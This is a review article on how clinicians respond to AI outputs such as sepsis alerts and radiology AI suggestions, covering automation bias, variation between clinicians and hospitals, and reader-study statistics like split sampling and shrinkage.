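# Variation in How Clinicians Respond to AI Outputs, and What It Means for Patient Safety

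## How clinicians respond to AI outputs and how differences cause harm

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate how ill a patient is, mark suspicious areas on scans, recommend treatments and draft text. These systems are now common. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) drew on a survey of 2,203 acute care hospitals and found that 81% of hospitals reported using AI in 2025. In most uses, the system shows a clinician an output, which may be a score, an alert, a marked image, a recommendation or a written passage, and the clinician's response is what they then do with it. Two clinicians can respond differently to the same output for the same patient, and so can two hospitals that bought the same product. Some of these differences do no harm and some protect patients, but others mean that a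 patient's care depends on which clinician is on shift.

### One alert, five responses

A sepsis alert is one example of an AI output. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and because early treatment matters, many US hospitals run software that screens patients for it. A common choice is the Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic Systems. In August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the model's second version and that more than 100 organisations still used the first (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The second version calculates a score from 0 to 100 for emergency and hospital patients every 15 minutes. When the score passes a level that the hospital has chosen, an alert appears in the patient's record.

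Suppose a sepsis alert appears at three in the morning for a woman who had bowel surgery two days ago. The doctor on duty can accept it, agreeing that the patient may be septic and ordering blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics. She can adapt it by ordering the tests but holding the antibiotics until the lactate result comes back. She can override it, which means deciding against an output she has seen. For example, she might examine the patient, attribute the fast pulse to pain and give painkillers instead. She can ignore it, closing the alert before she finishes reading because a patient in the next bay is bleeding. Or she may never see it, because the alert went to a nurse who is on break or the score is on a dashboard that nobody has open.

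An override, a hurried dismissal and an unseen alert can look much the same in hospital records, because each can appear as an alert with no orders after it. Only the override reflects a judgement about the patient. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues (2024) interviewed five resident doctors and five nurses who used the first version of the Epic model at a Chicago health system. They dismissed some alerts for clinical reasons, because the alert contradicted their own assessment or the team was already investigating for sepsis. They dismissed others because they were in the middle of something urgent or the patient belonged to another team. The software also had no way to reopen a closed alert, so a doctor who closed one during an emergency could not come back to it. Ten interviews at one institution cannot establish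 how common each reason is, but they do show why a count of overrides alone cannot measure safety, since dismissing an alert for a patient who is already on antibiotics does her no harm.

### Right outputs and wrong outputs

Whether a clinician's response to an AI output helps or harms depends on whether the output is correct, which the clinician does not know when responding. Reliance is appropriate when the clinician follows a correct output or rejects an incorrect one. Following an incorrect output is over-reliance, and the tendency to do so is called automation bias. Rejecting or ignoring a correct output is under-reliance.

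*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a stricter definition of appropriate reliance: the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. A doctor who accepts every alert from a very accurate system will usually be right, but she lacks this ability and will also accept the system's errors.

Clinicians who over-rely on a false sepsis alarm give the patient unnecessary antibiotics and fluids, and spend an hour of attention that another patient needed. Under-reliance on a true alarm delays treatment, and *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (January 2026) cites an estimate that sepsis mortality rises by about 8% with each hour of delay.

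Clinicians can also be misled when an AI system raises no alert. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, an April 2023 guidance page for British health service staff, warns that people under pressure may come to treat a missing flag as a sign of low risk. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) divides the errors of automation bias into commission, where clinicians follow bad advice, and omission, where they fail to act because nothing prompted them. The Epic model, for example, cannot produce an accurate score during a patient's first hour without a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. Wong and colleagues found that between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, met the criteria for sepsis during that gap, when the absence of an alert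 gave no information about the patient's risk.

Health Education England's page also describes confirmation bias, the uncritical acceptance of an output that agrees with the clinician's hunch, and rejection bias, the unthinking dismissal of one that contradicts it. A doctor with both biases finishes every case with the opinion she started with. If she and the system usually agree, her record will show a high rate of acceptance even though the system has changed none of her decisions.

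For this reason, some researchers record what people think before the AI output appears. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does this and uses two measures, both based on cases where the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right. Relative AI-reliance is how often people who started with the wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one. Relative self-reliance is how often people who started with the right answer kept it despite the AI's wrong advice. Reliance is appropriate when both are high. Someone who always switches, or never does, will score high on only one.

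All of this assumes that someone can establish the right answer afterwards. That is usually possible with a fracture but harder with sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored one locally trained model on 198,494 patient encounters against three definitions of sepsis in common use, and found that its performance varied substantially with the definition. An alert can therefore count as correct under one definition and as a false alarm under another, so whether a doctor who dismissed it is judged careful or too reluctant to rely on the model can depend on the definition used.

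### Warranted and unwarranted variation

Some differences in how clinicians respond are appropriate. The doctor on the surgical ward may override the alert because she knows something the model has no data on. The patient may have a long-standing condition that distorts her blood results, or may have said yesterday that she wants no further invasive treatment. A colleague accepts the same alert for a different patient, and both doctors are right. *Determinants of Medical Practice Variation Among Primary Care Physicians* (2020) describes this kind of variation as warranted because it follows differences in patients' clinical conditions or in what they want. Unwarranted variation is any difference in care that patients' needs, preferences or circumstances do not explain. It comes from factors such as access to resources and physicians' own opinions. *The Role of Electronic Medical Records in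 Reducing Unwarranted Clinical Variation* (2021) repeats a rule from the earlier literature, which is to keep variation across patients and limit it across clinicians.

Under this rule, a difference in response to an AI output is unwarranted if a second doctor, with no additional information about the patient, would respond differently to the same output. Uniform responses can still be unsafe. If every doctor in a hospital follows the same wrong alert, there is no variation between them, but every patient gets the wrong treatment.

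Concern about unwarranted variation is much older than clinical AI. Researchers first studied it by comparing districts, a method called small area analysis (*Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation*, 2017). The American researcher John Wennberg argued that illness and patient preference could not explain most of the variation in clinical practice. According to *What is quality in long covid care?*, the *Atlas of Variation* that he and his colleagues introduced in 1999 and a British counterpart from 2010 mapped wide regional differences in the rates of procedures from arthroscopy to hysterectomy. Health services used the maps to look for patients who were getting too little treatment, too much, or the wrong kind. Health systems have since tried to reduce variation with guidelines, decision aids for patients, computerised decision support, performance feedback and financial incentives,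 but *Practice variation and practice guidelines* (2018) judges that these had achieved little.

AI looked like a better remedy. In a review article on five decades of such variation, Ostrovsky, Haran and Novack (2026) explain that AI was attractive because an algorithm would give the same answer every time and because randomised trials found that AI assistance improved clinicians' performance on average. There is some evidence for the consistency. *Assessing the decision quality of artificial intelligence and oncologists of different experience* (2023) compared a Chinese system for breast cancer treatment with physicians. The system's recommendations conformed to the guidelines in 97.5% of cases, and the physicians' decisions in 80.0%. Conformity varied between physicians with a standard deviation of 7.9 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for the system when it was scored on the same physicians'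 groups of cases. But the study compared the system's answers with the physicians' own, so it doesn't show what physicians would have decided after seeing the system's recommendations, which is where the variation would return.

London (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, argued that AI might expand unwarranted variation, partly because developers train these systems on records of existing practice, with its gaps and unequal treatment, and then install them in the same health systems that produced the records. His argument also rests on the difference between predicting an outcome and intervening to change it. Tobacco-stained fingers may predict lung cancer, but cleaning them will not prevent it. In London's notation, the probability of an outcome t given a measurement m, p(t | m), differs from the probability of t if someone intervenes to make m so, p(t | do(m)). A sepsis score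 is the first kind of probability. It estimates how likely a patient is to have or develop sepsis, but not the effect of starting antibiotics now. Clinicians have to infer that effect from the score, and they do so in different ways.

Giving doctors the same AI recommendation can even make their decisions vary more. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), doctors chose doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Doses varied more from doctor to doctor when the recommended dose was higher than doctors without advice tended to choose, and less when it was lower. The same thing happened when the advice came from a peer, so the effect may be due more to advice in general than to AI.

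Most of the published evidence is consistent with both the hopeful view and London's view, because it is about averages. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that about 86% reported favourable results, usually on short-term measures of task performance and seldom on patient outcomes. Average performance can rise whether the spread between clinicians narrows or widens.

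### How sites come to differ

Clinicians' responses to AI outputs vary between sites as well as between individuals. Each site (a hospital, clinic or screening unit) has its own staff, workflow and AI settings, which shape the response before any individual clinician makes a choice.

The most visible setting is the alert threshold. Wong and colleagues calculated the score at which the Epic model would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each of four US health systems. It was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If each had set its alarm at that level, a patient with a score of 30 would have triggered an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not in Cleveland or Georgia. Some of this difference is deliberate and sensible. Every site had adjusted the model to its own past patients, so the same score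 means different things at different sites, and a single national threshold would have caught very different shares of sepsis cases at each.

Using the same alert threshold does not make clinicians respond in the same way. The Korean hospitals in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) all set their alert at a score of 90 and trained their ward staff beforehand. They did not introduce a compulsory response, so clinicians decided what to do when a score reached 90. The older warning scores that staff saw beside the new one also differed between hospitals.

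Sites also change the form of an alert, often because their own staff ask them to. *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases* (2022) describes a simple rule-based alert, with no AI, that warned anaesthetists about high gas flows at five University of California health systems. The five systems started from one design but ended up with two thresholds and three kinds of display: a window that staff had to dismiss before they could continue working, a notice that did not block them, and an entry on a flow sheet. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026), pop-up windows can prompt immediate action but also tire people out, while a score on a dashboard doesn't interrupt anyone but is easier to miss. The choice of display may therefore affect whether a busy anaesthetist overrides an alert or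 never sees it.

Hospitals also differ in who receives the output. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a 2023 review, found that some hospitals send alerts to dedicated staff, who contact the treating team, while others send them directly to bedside clinicians. Using dedicated staff keeps false alarms from reaching everyone else. Direct alerts suit small sites that have no staff to spare, but they lead to more bedside reviews, often more than clinicians felt they could manage. In one hospital, physicians preferred a nurse's call to an electronic alert but still found the calls disruptive, and the nurses often found the physicians too busy to reach. The choice of recipient can matter for patients. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which covers alerts for deteriorating patients, describes a group that first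 alerted the charge nurse, saw no effect on clinical outcomes, and then redirected the alerts to the rapid response nurse.

Staffing and training also matter, because an alert needs someone who is free to act on it and knows what it means. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) offers two explanations. The model may have become less accurate as the mix of patients changed, and even accurate alerts disrupt a ward that is short of resources. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) argues that bad implementation causes many more AI tools to fail than weak models do, with examples such as an output that arrives too late to help or one that shifts work unnoticed from physicians to nurses. Health Education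 England expects clinicians who are newer to a task to rely more on the AI, so if a site has mostly junior staff at night, they may respond to the same software differently from the day staff. Laboratory speed also has an effect, because more patients spend their first hour without a usable sepsis score where blood counts come back slowly.

Finally, the same model is more accurate in some places than in others. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Epic model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 in Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth. At the 60% threshold, 13% of the patients who triggered an alert in Michigan had sepsis, compared with 26% in Oregon. A Michigan nurse would have seen about seven false alarms for each true one, and an Oregon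 nurse about three. Wong and colleagues attribute the spread partly to differences between the sites' patients. The two sites made up only of specialist referral centres had sicker patients, and more of their sepsis began after admission, when it is harder to predict.

The problem extends beyond one company's product. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a September 2026 review, reported a pooled AUROC of 0.913 for sepsis models and estimated that it could be anywhere from 0.660 to 0.983 in a comparable new population. A hospital cannot know where in that range its model falls without testing it. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (2025) reported that, of the US hospitals that used machine learning in 2024, 70.7% said they checked the accuracy of all or most of their models, and 58.1% monitored them after launch.

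### Equal averages, unequal risk

Differences between clinicians and differences between sites can multiply each other, and an invented example makes this easy to see. Let q be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Let a be the chance that the clinician ends up right when the AI is right, and b the chance that she ends up right when the AI is wrong. Then

final accuracy = q·a + (1 − q)·b.

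Clinician A nearly always goes along with the AI. Clinician B checks it, and now and then talks herself out of a correct output.

| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| a: right when the AI is right | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| b: right when the AI is wrong | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Final accuracy at a site where q = 0.9 | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Final accuracy at a site where q = 0.7 | 78.3% | 90.3% |

At the site where the AI is right in 90% of cases, a manager who compares final accuracy will find no difference between clinicians A and B, because each makes 79 errors per 1,000 cases. But 70 of A's errors fall on the 100 patients for whom the AI was wrong, while B makes 16 errors among those patients and 63 among the rest. At a site where the AI is right in only 70% of cases, A would make 217 errors per 1,000 cases and B would make 97, a difference in risk that their equal averages at the first site concealed.

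In the formula, final accuracy changes with q at a rate of a − b, which is 0.69 for A and 0.09 for B. For every ten percentage points of accuracy that the AI loses, A loses 6.9 and B loses 0.9. A also gains more when the AI is better, and at a site where the AI is right 95% of the time, A is three points more accurate than B. B is therefore not always the more accurate clinician, but her patients depend less on the quality of the software, which matters most where nobody has checked it.

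Both a and b reflect the clinician's own skill as well as reliance on the AI. Suppose A and B would each score 85% without AI, both on cases the AI gets right and on cases it gets wrong. Suppose also that each case is a yes-or-no question and that neither clinician abandons an answer the AI agrees with. A's figures then imply that she accepts the AI's correction in 93% of cases where she was initially wrong and the AI was right, and gives up her own correct answer in 65% of cases where the AI was wrong. For B the figures are 53% and about 1%. The effect of assistance, meaning the change in one clinician's performance between working without the AI and working with it, is then a gain of 7.1 points for both at the better site. At the worse site, B still gains 5.3 points but A loses 6.7, so the same product harms A's patients there.

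The example uses a value of b as low as 0.30 to make the effect easy to see, but the weakness it represents is real. In the experiments of *Do as AI say* (2021), physicians at all levels of expertise often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice. Imaging experiments have also measured large differences between radiologists who worked with the same AI.

Accuracy is also a crude measure, because it counts a missed case of sepsis and an unnecessary course of antibiotics as one error each. About 3% of the encounters in the Epic study met the criteria for sepsis, so a system that never raised an alert would have been right 97% of the time while missing every case. A proper calculation for sepsis would need separate values of q, a and b for patients with and without the condition, and a judgement about how much worse one mistake is than the other.

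The biggest simplification is that a and b stay fixed when clinicians change sites, whereas real clinicians adjust. Those who see mostly false alarms learn to discount them, which raises b and lowers a. This seems to have already happened to the hospital clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), who rarely found sepsis pop-ups accurate or informative. Harder patients may lower both a and b. Adjustment can also make matters worse, and Health Education England warns that staff may grow less critical of a system the longer it performs well. In that case, b falls while the system is performing well, when hardly anyone has reason to measure it, and people discover the loss only after the AI's accuracy has dropped.

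## Imaging experiments that give many readers the same AI

Radiology researchers can directly see how clinicians differ in their use of AI by running reader studies, in which many clinicians view the same kind of image with the same system's output. Each reader interprets a set of past scans, partly with the AI output on screen and partly without it. The researchers score the answers against a reference, which may come from a biopsy, years of follow-up or a panel of experts. The usual scores are the AUROC, sensitivity (the share of patients with the condition whom the reader identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without it whom the reader clears). Since all the readers use the same software, differences in how assistance affects them come from the readers themselves, the cases they were given, or chance.

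Researchers also have to decide whether a reader sees each scan once or twice. If she reads the same scan with and without AI, they can compare her two readings directly, but she may remember the scan, so researchers usually leave several weeks between readings. Giving her different scans each time avoids this problem, but one batch may happen to be harder than the other.

### Effects of assistance in 140 radiologists

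In a March 2024 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Yu and colleagues used both arrangements to measure how AI assistance affected each of 140 radiologists. The images were chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford University's health system. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that had performed about as well as board-certified radiologists in earlier tests. For each X-ray, it gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or any abnormality. The radiologists saw these numbers beside the image, with no marks on it and no explanation.

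Of the 140 radiologists, 107 worked for teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for hospitals. Each read 60 cases, 30 with AI and 30 without, and never saw a case twice. The other 33 worked for the Vinmec health system in Vietnam. Each read 60 cases four times, once for each combination of with or without AI and with or without the patient's clinical history, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case.

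The radiologists gave a probability for each finding. The reference was the average probability that five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital gave for the same case. If the five said 91, 92, 92, 100 and 100, the reference would be 95, and a radiologist who said 80 would have an absolute error of 15 points. The effect of assistance was a radiologist's average error without AI minus the average error with it, so a positive number means AI helped.

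Across all 15 findings, AI's effect ranged from −1.295 points for the radiologist it harmed most to +1.440 for the one it helped most. These effects are small on a 100-point scale, partly because some of the findings are rare and nearly everyone rules them out correctly with or without AI. A change of one point could still move a radiologist past many colleagues, because average errors without AI ran only from 6.1 to 14.2 points and half of the radiologists fell within a band about two points wide. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from −8.914 to +5.563. When Yu and colleagues divided the radiologists at the median effect, the upper half had gained 0.47 points on average and the lower half had lost 0.36.

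Radiologists' reported years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and earlier use of AI tools did not help predict who would benefit more from AI. Yu and colleagues built a prediction from all three using half of the radiologists, tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The radiologists with the lower predicted benefit gained 0.091 points and those with the higher predicted benefit gained 0.070, which is no real difference and, if anything, the reverse of the prediction. Skill without AI did not reliably predict who would benefit either, but it did predict who would be accurate with AI, because the better readers mostly remained better.

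The AI's error mattered much more. When its probability was within 20 points of the reference, assistance reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, assistance increased their error by 16.8 points, although this band had only 371 assessments, against about 176,000 in the most accurate band. The direction of the AI's error also mattered. An AI probability that was 20 to 40 points too high added 2.9 points to the radiologists' error, while one that was too low by the same amount was associated with a 2.7-point reduction. These were the model's real predictions on real patients, so the X-rays with large AI errors may have been unusual in other ways, and Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a psychological mechanism from the pattern.

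### Why weak readers can seem to gain most

Reader studies can appear to show that the weakest readers gain most from AI even when this is false. Many people expect this result because the weakest readers have the most mistakes to correct, and that expectation may well be right in some settings.

Four hypothetical readers, P, Q, R and S, each have a true average error of 10 points, with or without AI. Over a limited number of cases, though, chance raises or lowers their measured errors.

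| Reader | Unaided error, cases 1–30 | Unaided error, cases 31–60 | Unaided error, all 60 | Error with AI | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 14 | 12 | 13 | 10 | +3 |
| Q | 14 | 8 | 11 | 10 | +1 |
| R | 6 | 12 | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| S | 6 | 8 | 7 | 10 | −3 |

Reader P had bad luck without AI and reader S had good luck, and both returned to their usual level when they were next measured. As a result, P looks like the weakest reader and seems to gain three points from AI, while S looks like the strongest and seems to lose three. This is regression to the mean, and it appears whenever a researcher uses the same readings, affected by luck, to judge both a person's skill and that person's improvement.

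The algebra shows where the false link comes from. Let x be a reader's true unaided error, g the true gain from AI, and e the luck in measuring x. A researcher who plots measured gain against measured unaided error will find a slope of about

(Cov(g, x) + Var(e)) / (Var(x) + Var(e)),

where Var is the variance, or spread, of a quantity and Cov is the covariance, or how far two quantities move together. The correct slope is Cov(g, x) / Var(x). Luck adds Var(e) to the top of the fraction because a bad run raises the measured error and the measured gain together. In the example the four readers don't truly differ, so Cov(g, x) and Var(x) are both zero and the slope is exactly 1, all of it luck.

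Split sampling removes the problem because the researcher measures skill on one set of cases and gain on another. Suppose the researcher uses cases 1–30 to classify P and Q as weak (14) and R and S as strong (6), then measures gain on cases 31–60. P now gains 2, Q loses 2, R gains 2 and S loses 2. The average gain is zero for both the weak pair and the strong pair, which is the right answer.

Yu and colleagues did this one case at a time. Each unaided case took a turn at measuring the gain, while the same radiologist's other unaided cases measured skill. They also ran the analysis the careless way, with all the cases on both sides, and found a strong and highly significant link, with 0.36 points of extra gain for each extra point of unaided error. With split sampling, they could no longer distinguish the link from zero. (Split sampling leaves Var(e) in the bottom of the fraction, where it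 makes real slopes look flatter, so they corrected for that separately.)

Luck also exaggerates how much individuals differ. The apparent gains in the table run from −3 to +3 although nobody's true gain is anything but zero. Yu and colleagues therefore pulled each radiologist's estimate towards the group average, a step that statisticians call shrinkage, and pulled noisier estimates further. If r is a radiologist's raw gain, s its standard error, m the group average and t² the variance of true gains between radiologists, the shrunken gain is

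(s²·m + t²·r) / (s² + t²).

With m = 0 and t² = 1, a raw gain of 4 points becomes 2 if its standard error is 1, and only 0.8 if its standard error is 2. The researchers estimated t² by taking the observed spread and subtracting the part that sampling error would produce. The ranges reported above were calculated after shrinkage, which is a good reason to take them seriously.

A later analysis of data from the same project suggests that unaided skill may matter after all, in combination with how well radiologists' confidence matches their accuracy. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) included 227 radiologists, scored each answer as right or wrong, and used the same kind of split sampling. Less accurate radiologists gained slightly more from AI, but the result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052). Martin then added calibration, which is how closely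 a person's average confidence matches their accuracy. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average and right 90% of the time is overconfident by five points.

Both traits were significant when included in the model together. A radiologist one standard deviation less accurate than average gained 0.69 percentage points more from AI, and one who was one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 more. The combination is plausible, since a reader needs both mistakes to correct and some sense of when she is likely to be making one. But the evidence is still too fragile for a hospital to use in deciding who should have AI. Neither trait was significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists, and the calibration result was not significant under two other measures of calibration.

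### How radiologists weigh the AI against their own reading

The same experiment also gives some idea of why an accurate AI helped so little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a working paper first issued in 2023, analyses data from all 227 radiologists. Its main results concern two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

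On these findings, CheXpert had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's probability and a radiologist's own would have reached 0.88. Seeing the AI's probabilities influenced the radiologists, narrowing the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%. But their average error did not fall, and only 48% of them did better with AI than without it. Clinical history, which CheXpert did not receive, reduced their error by 4.0%.

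Agarwal and colleagues compared this behaviour with Bayes' rule, the standard method for combining evidence. A radiologist starts with the odds from her own reading and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the AI gives that output when the finding is present than when it is absent. In logarithms, with a weight on each part,

log(final odds) = α·log(AI's likelihood ratio) + β·log(own odds).

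Someone who follows Bayes' rule has α = 1 and β = 1. The estimates for the radiologists were α = 0.26 and β = 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight relative to their own reading. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a finding, and the AI gives an output that is ten times as likely when the finding is present as when it is absent. If everything in the AI output were new to her, she should raise her estimate to 71%, but with the estimated weights she raises it only to 35%.

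Giving the AI too little weight cannot fully explain the results, however, because some of the radiologists' decisions got worse with AI. A radiologist who only underweights the AI still adjusts in the right direction, but not far enough, so the AI might fail to help her but could not make her decisions worse. In the model that best fits the data, radiologists also make the mistake of treating the AI as an independent second opinion, even though its output is based on the same X-ray.

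Suppose 15% of patients have a finding, and the AI gives one patient a 30% probability of having it. On its own, that figure is evidence for the finding. But it may reflect the same faint shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account. In that case, 30% may be a reason to lower her estimate, because a clearer shadow would have scored higher. In the experiment, radiologists tended to raise their probabilities when the AI's figure was between 20% and 60%, although correctly combining that figure with their own reading would have lowered them. AI assistance improved radiologists' answers when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, or when the radiologists were unsure. It made their answers worse when the AI was unsure, or when they had already confidently ruled the finding out.

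The same radiologists relied too little on the AI on average and still made errors by following it. A hospital that urged them to trust it more would fix the first problem but might worsen the second. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists get better at combining the AI's output with their own reading, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one 2019 model, and the estimated weights depend on the assumption that the radiologists' reported probabilities capture whatever information they and the AI both drew from the image. The weights also varied between radiologists, so the same output would affect them differently.

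### Experience and wrong suggestions

Experience made little difference in the chest X-ray study but a large difference in a breast imaging experiment from May 2023. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a BI-RADS category for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

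| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a test with only correct suggestions would have found hardly any difference between them. In the previous section's accuracy formula, *a* barely changed with experience, while *b* more than doubled. But even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that exaggerated the suspicion, which would mean extra tests for healthy women.

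These percentages reflect reactions to supposed AI advice rather than to a working product, as *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out. Nearly a third of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. The main comparison was between right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't measure the effect of assistance. An inexperienced reader's fall from 79.7% to 19.8% combines any gain from the right suggestions with the loss from the wrong ones.

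That last point explains much of the apparent disagreement with Yu and colleagues. They compared each radiologist with and without AI, averaging over correct and incorrect outputs. A junior and a senior radiologist can therefore show the same average effect while differing on the incorrect outputs, like clinicians A and B in the previous section. Yu and colleagues tested whether experience predicted that average effect, but did not report whether more experienced radiologists did better when the AI was badly wrong. Since CheXpert rarely made large errors, an advantage limited to those cases would barely have affected their results.

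The two experiments also gave readers different kinds of AI output. The mammography readers saw a suggested BI-RADS category that they could copy, while the chest radiologists saw a probability, such as 40%, and still had to decide what to report. Before they began, the chest radiologists had read about CheXpert's accuracy and seen 50 example outputs. Dratsch and colleagues first gave their readers ten correct suggestions. The experiments also defined experience differently. Yu and colleagues divided their group at six years, while the mammography experiment split only 27 readers into three levels, so the 45.5% figure comes from a small number of readers.

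I would not treat either result as cancelling the other out.

A hospital has little reason to use years of experience to predict which readers will benefit from AI overall, but more reason to use it to predict who will follow the AI's mistakes.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports an experiment in which nine readers assessed the same brain scans with and without AI, a comparison the mammography study lacked. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers.

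Experience seems to offer less protection when the AI misses something. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers with a median of 14 years' experience from the British health service's breast screening programme. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product from Lunit. On the 14 cancers that the AI did not mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on those images.

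On the 14 healthy cases where the AI had marked something, specificity rose from 21% to 39% with AI, so the false marks did not reduce it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a July 2026 news report on the same study, describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI and two did so with it. The AI's three marks on that image had low scores of 10% to 35%, which may have reassured the readers. Both changes are consistent with readers becoming less inclined to recall women once they had the AI. But the numbers are small, and everyone read without AI first, so the order of the readings may have contributed. An expert can inspect and reject a false mark, but has no mark to check when the AI misses something.

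### Results for individual readers since 2025

Several recent studies report each reader's results, and the reader who scores lowest without AI often gains the most. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* (2026), the lowest AUROC among five readers rose from 0.791 to 0.951 with AI, which made that reader the best of the five, while the highest rose from 0.896 to 0.937. In *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification* (2026), three surgeons judged skeletal maturity on 50 X-rays each. With AI, their accuracy rose from 72% to 86%, from 78% to 88% and from 86% to 88%, which reduced the gap between best and worst from 14 points to two.

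Regression to the mean would produce these results, because each study measured skill and gain on the same readings. In the stroke study, the five readers averaged 0.848 without AI. If the weakest reader's true level were also 0.848 and the lower score were due to bad luck, that reader's gain would drop from 0.160 to 0.103, much closer to the group's average gain of 0.079. That is the extreme case, and some of the extra gain is probably real. In the spine study, each X-ray counted for two percentage points, so the senior surgeon's improvement amounted to one X-ray.

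In other studies, readers responded unevenly to the same system. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026), sensitivity improved for all 13 readers, by between 18 and 66 percentage points, and specificity improved for ten of them. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (2025) tested three radiologists on X-rays of children with a possible bowel obstruction. With AI, one radiologist's specificity rose by 37.6 percentage points from a low 55%. The group's sensitivity stayed near 50%, although the AI alone detected 81.7% of cases. The radiologists seem to have used the AI to dismiss false alarms but made little use of it to find the cases they were missing.

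More experienced radiologists are not always more accurate. Of the two radiologists in *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model* (2025), the one with 15 years of experience was more accurate before using AI, but only the one with 26 years improved significantly with it.

AI can also reduce differences between readers. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* (2026), the less experienced of the five clinicians improved most with AI help, and agreement among the five rose from 0.49 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

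Pooling studies has not settled which readers gain more from AI. A 2026 meta-analysis of three-dimensional mammography, *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, found no significant improvement with AI for junior or senior radiologists. For fractures, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026) found that junior clinicians using AI performed worse than seniors using AI. This difference appeared only after adjusting for the type of scan, and it does not show which group gained more. Split sampling would help, but it needs each reader's answer on each case, which none of the lung-nodule studies in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026) reported.

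### From the reading experiment to the hospital

Radiologists in a reader study know that no patient is waiting for their answer, but this does not necessarily make them careless. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, participants were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the X-rays, and paying a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. But the participants had no time limit and no queue of urgent scans, and they spent almost three minutes on each patient. A tired radiologist near the end of a night shift might check the AI less carefully or ignore it altogether.

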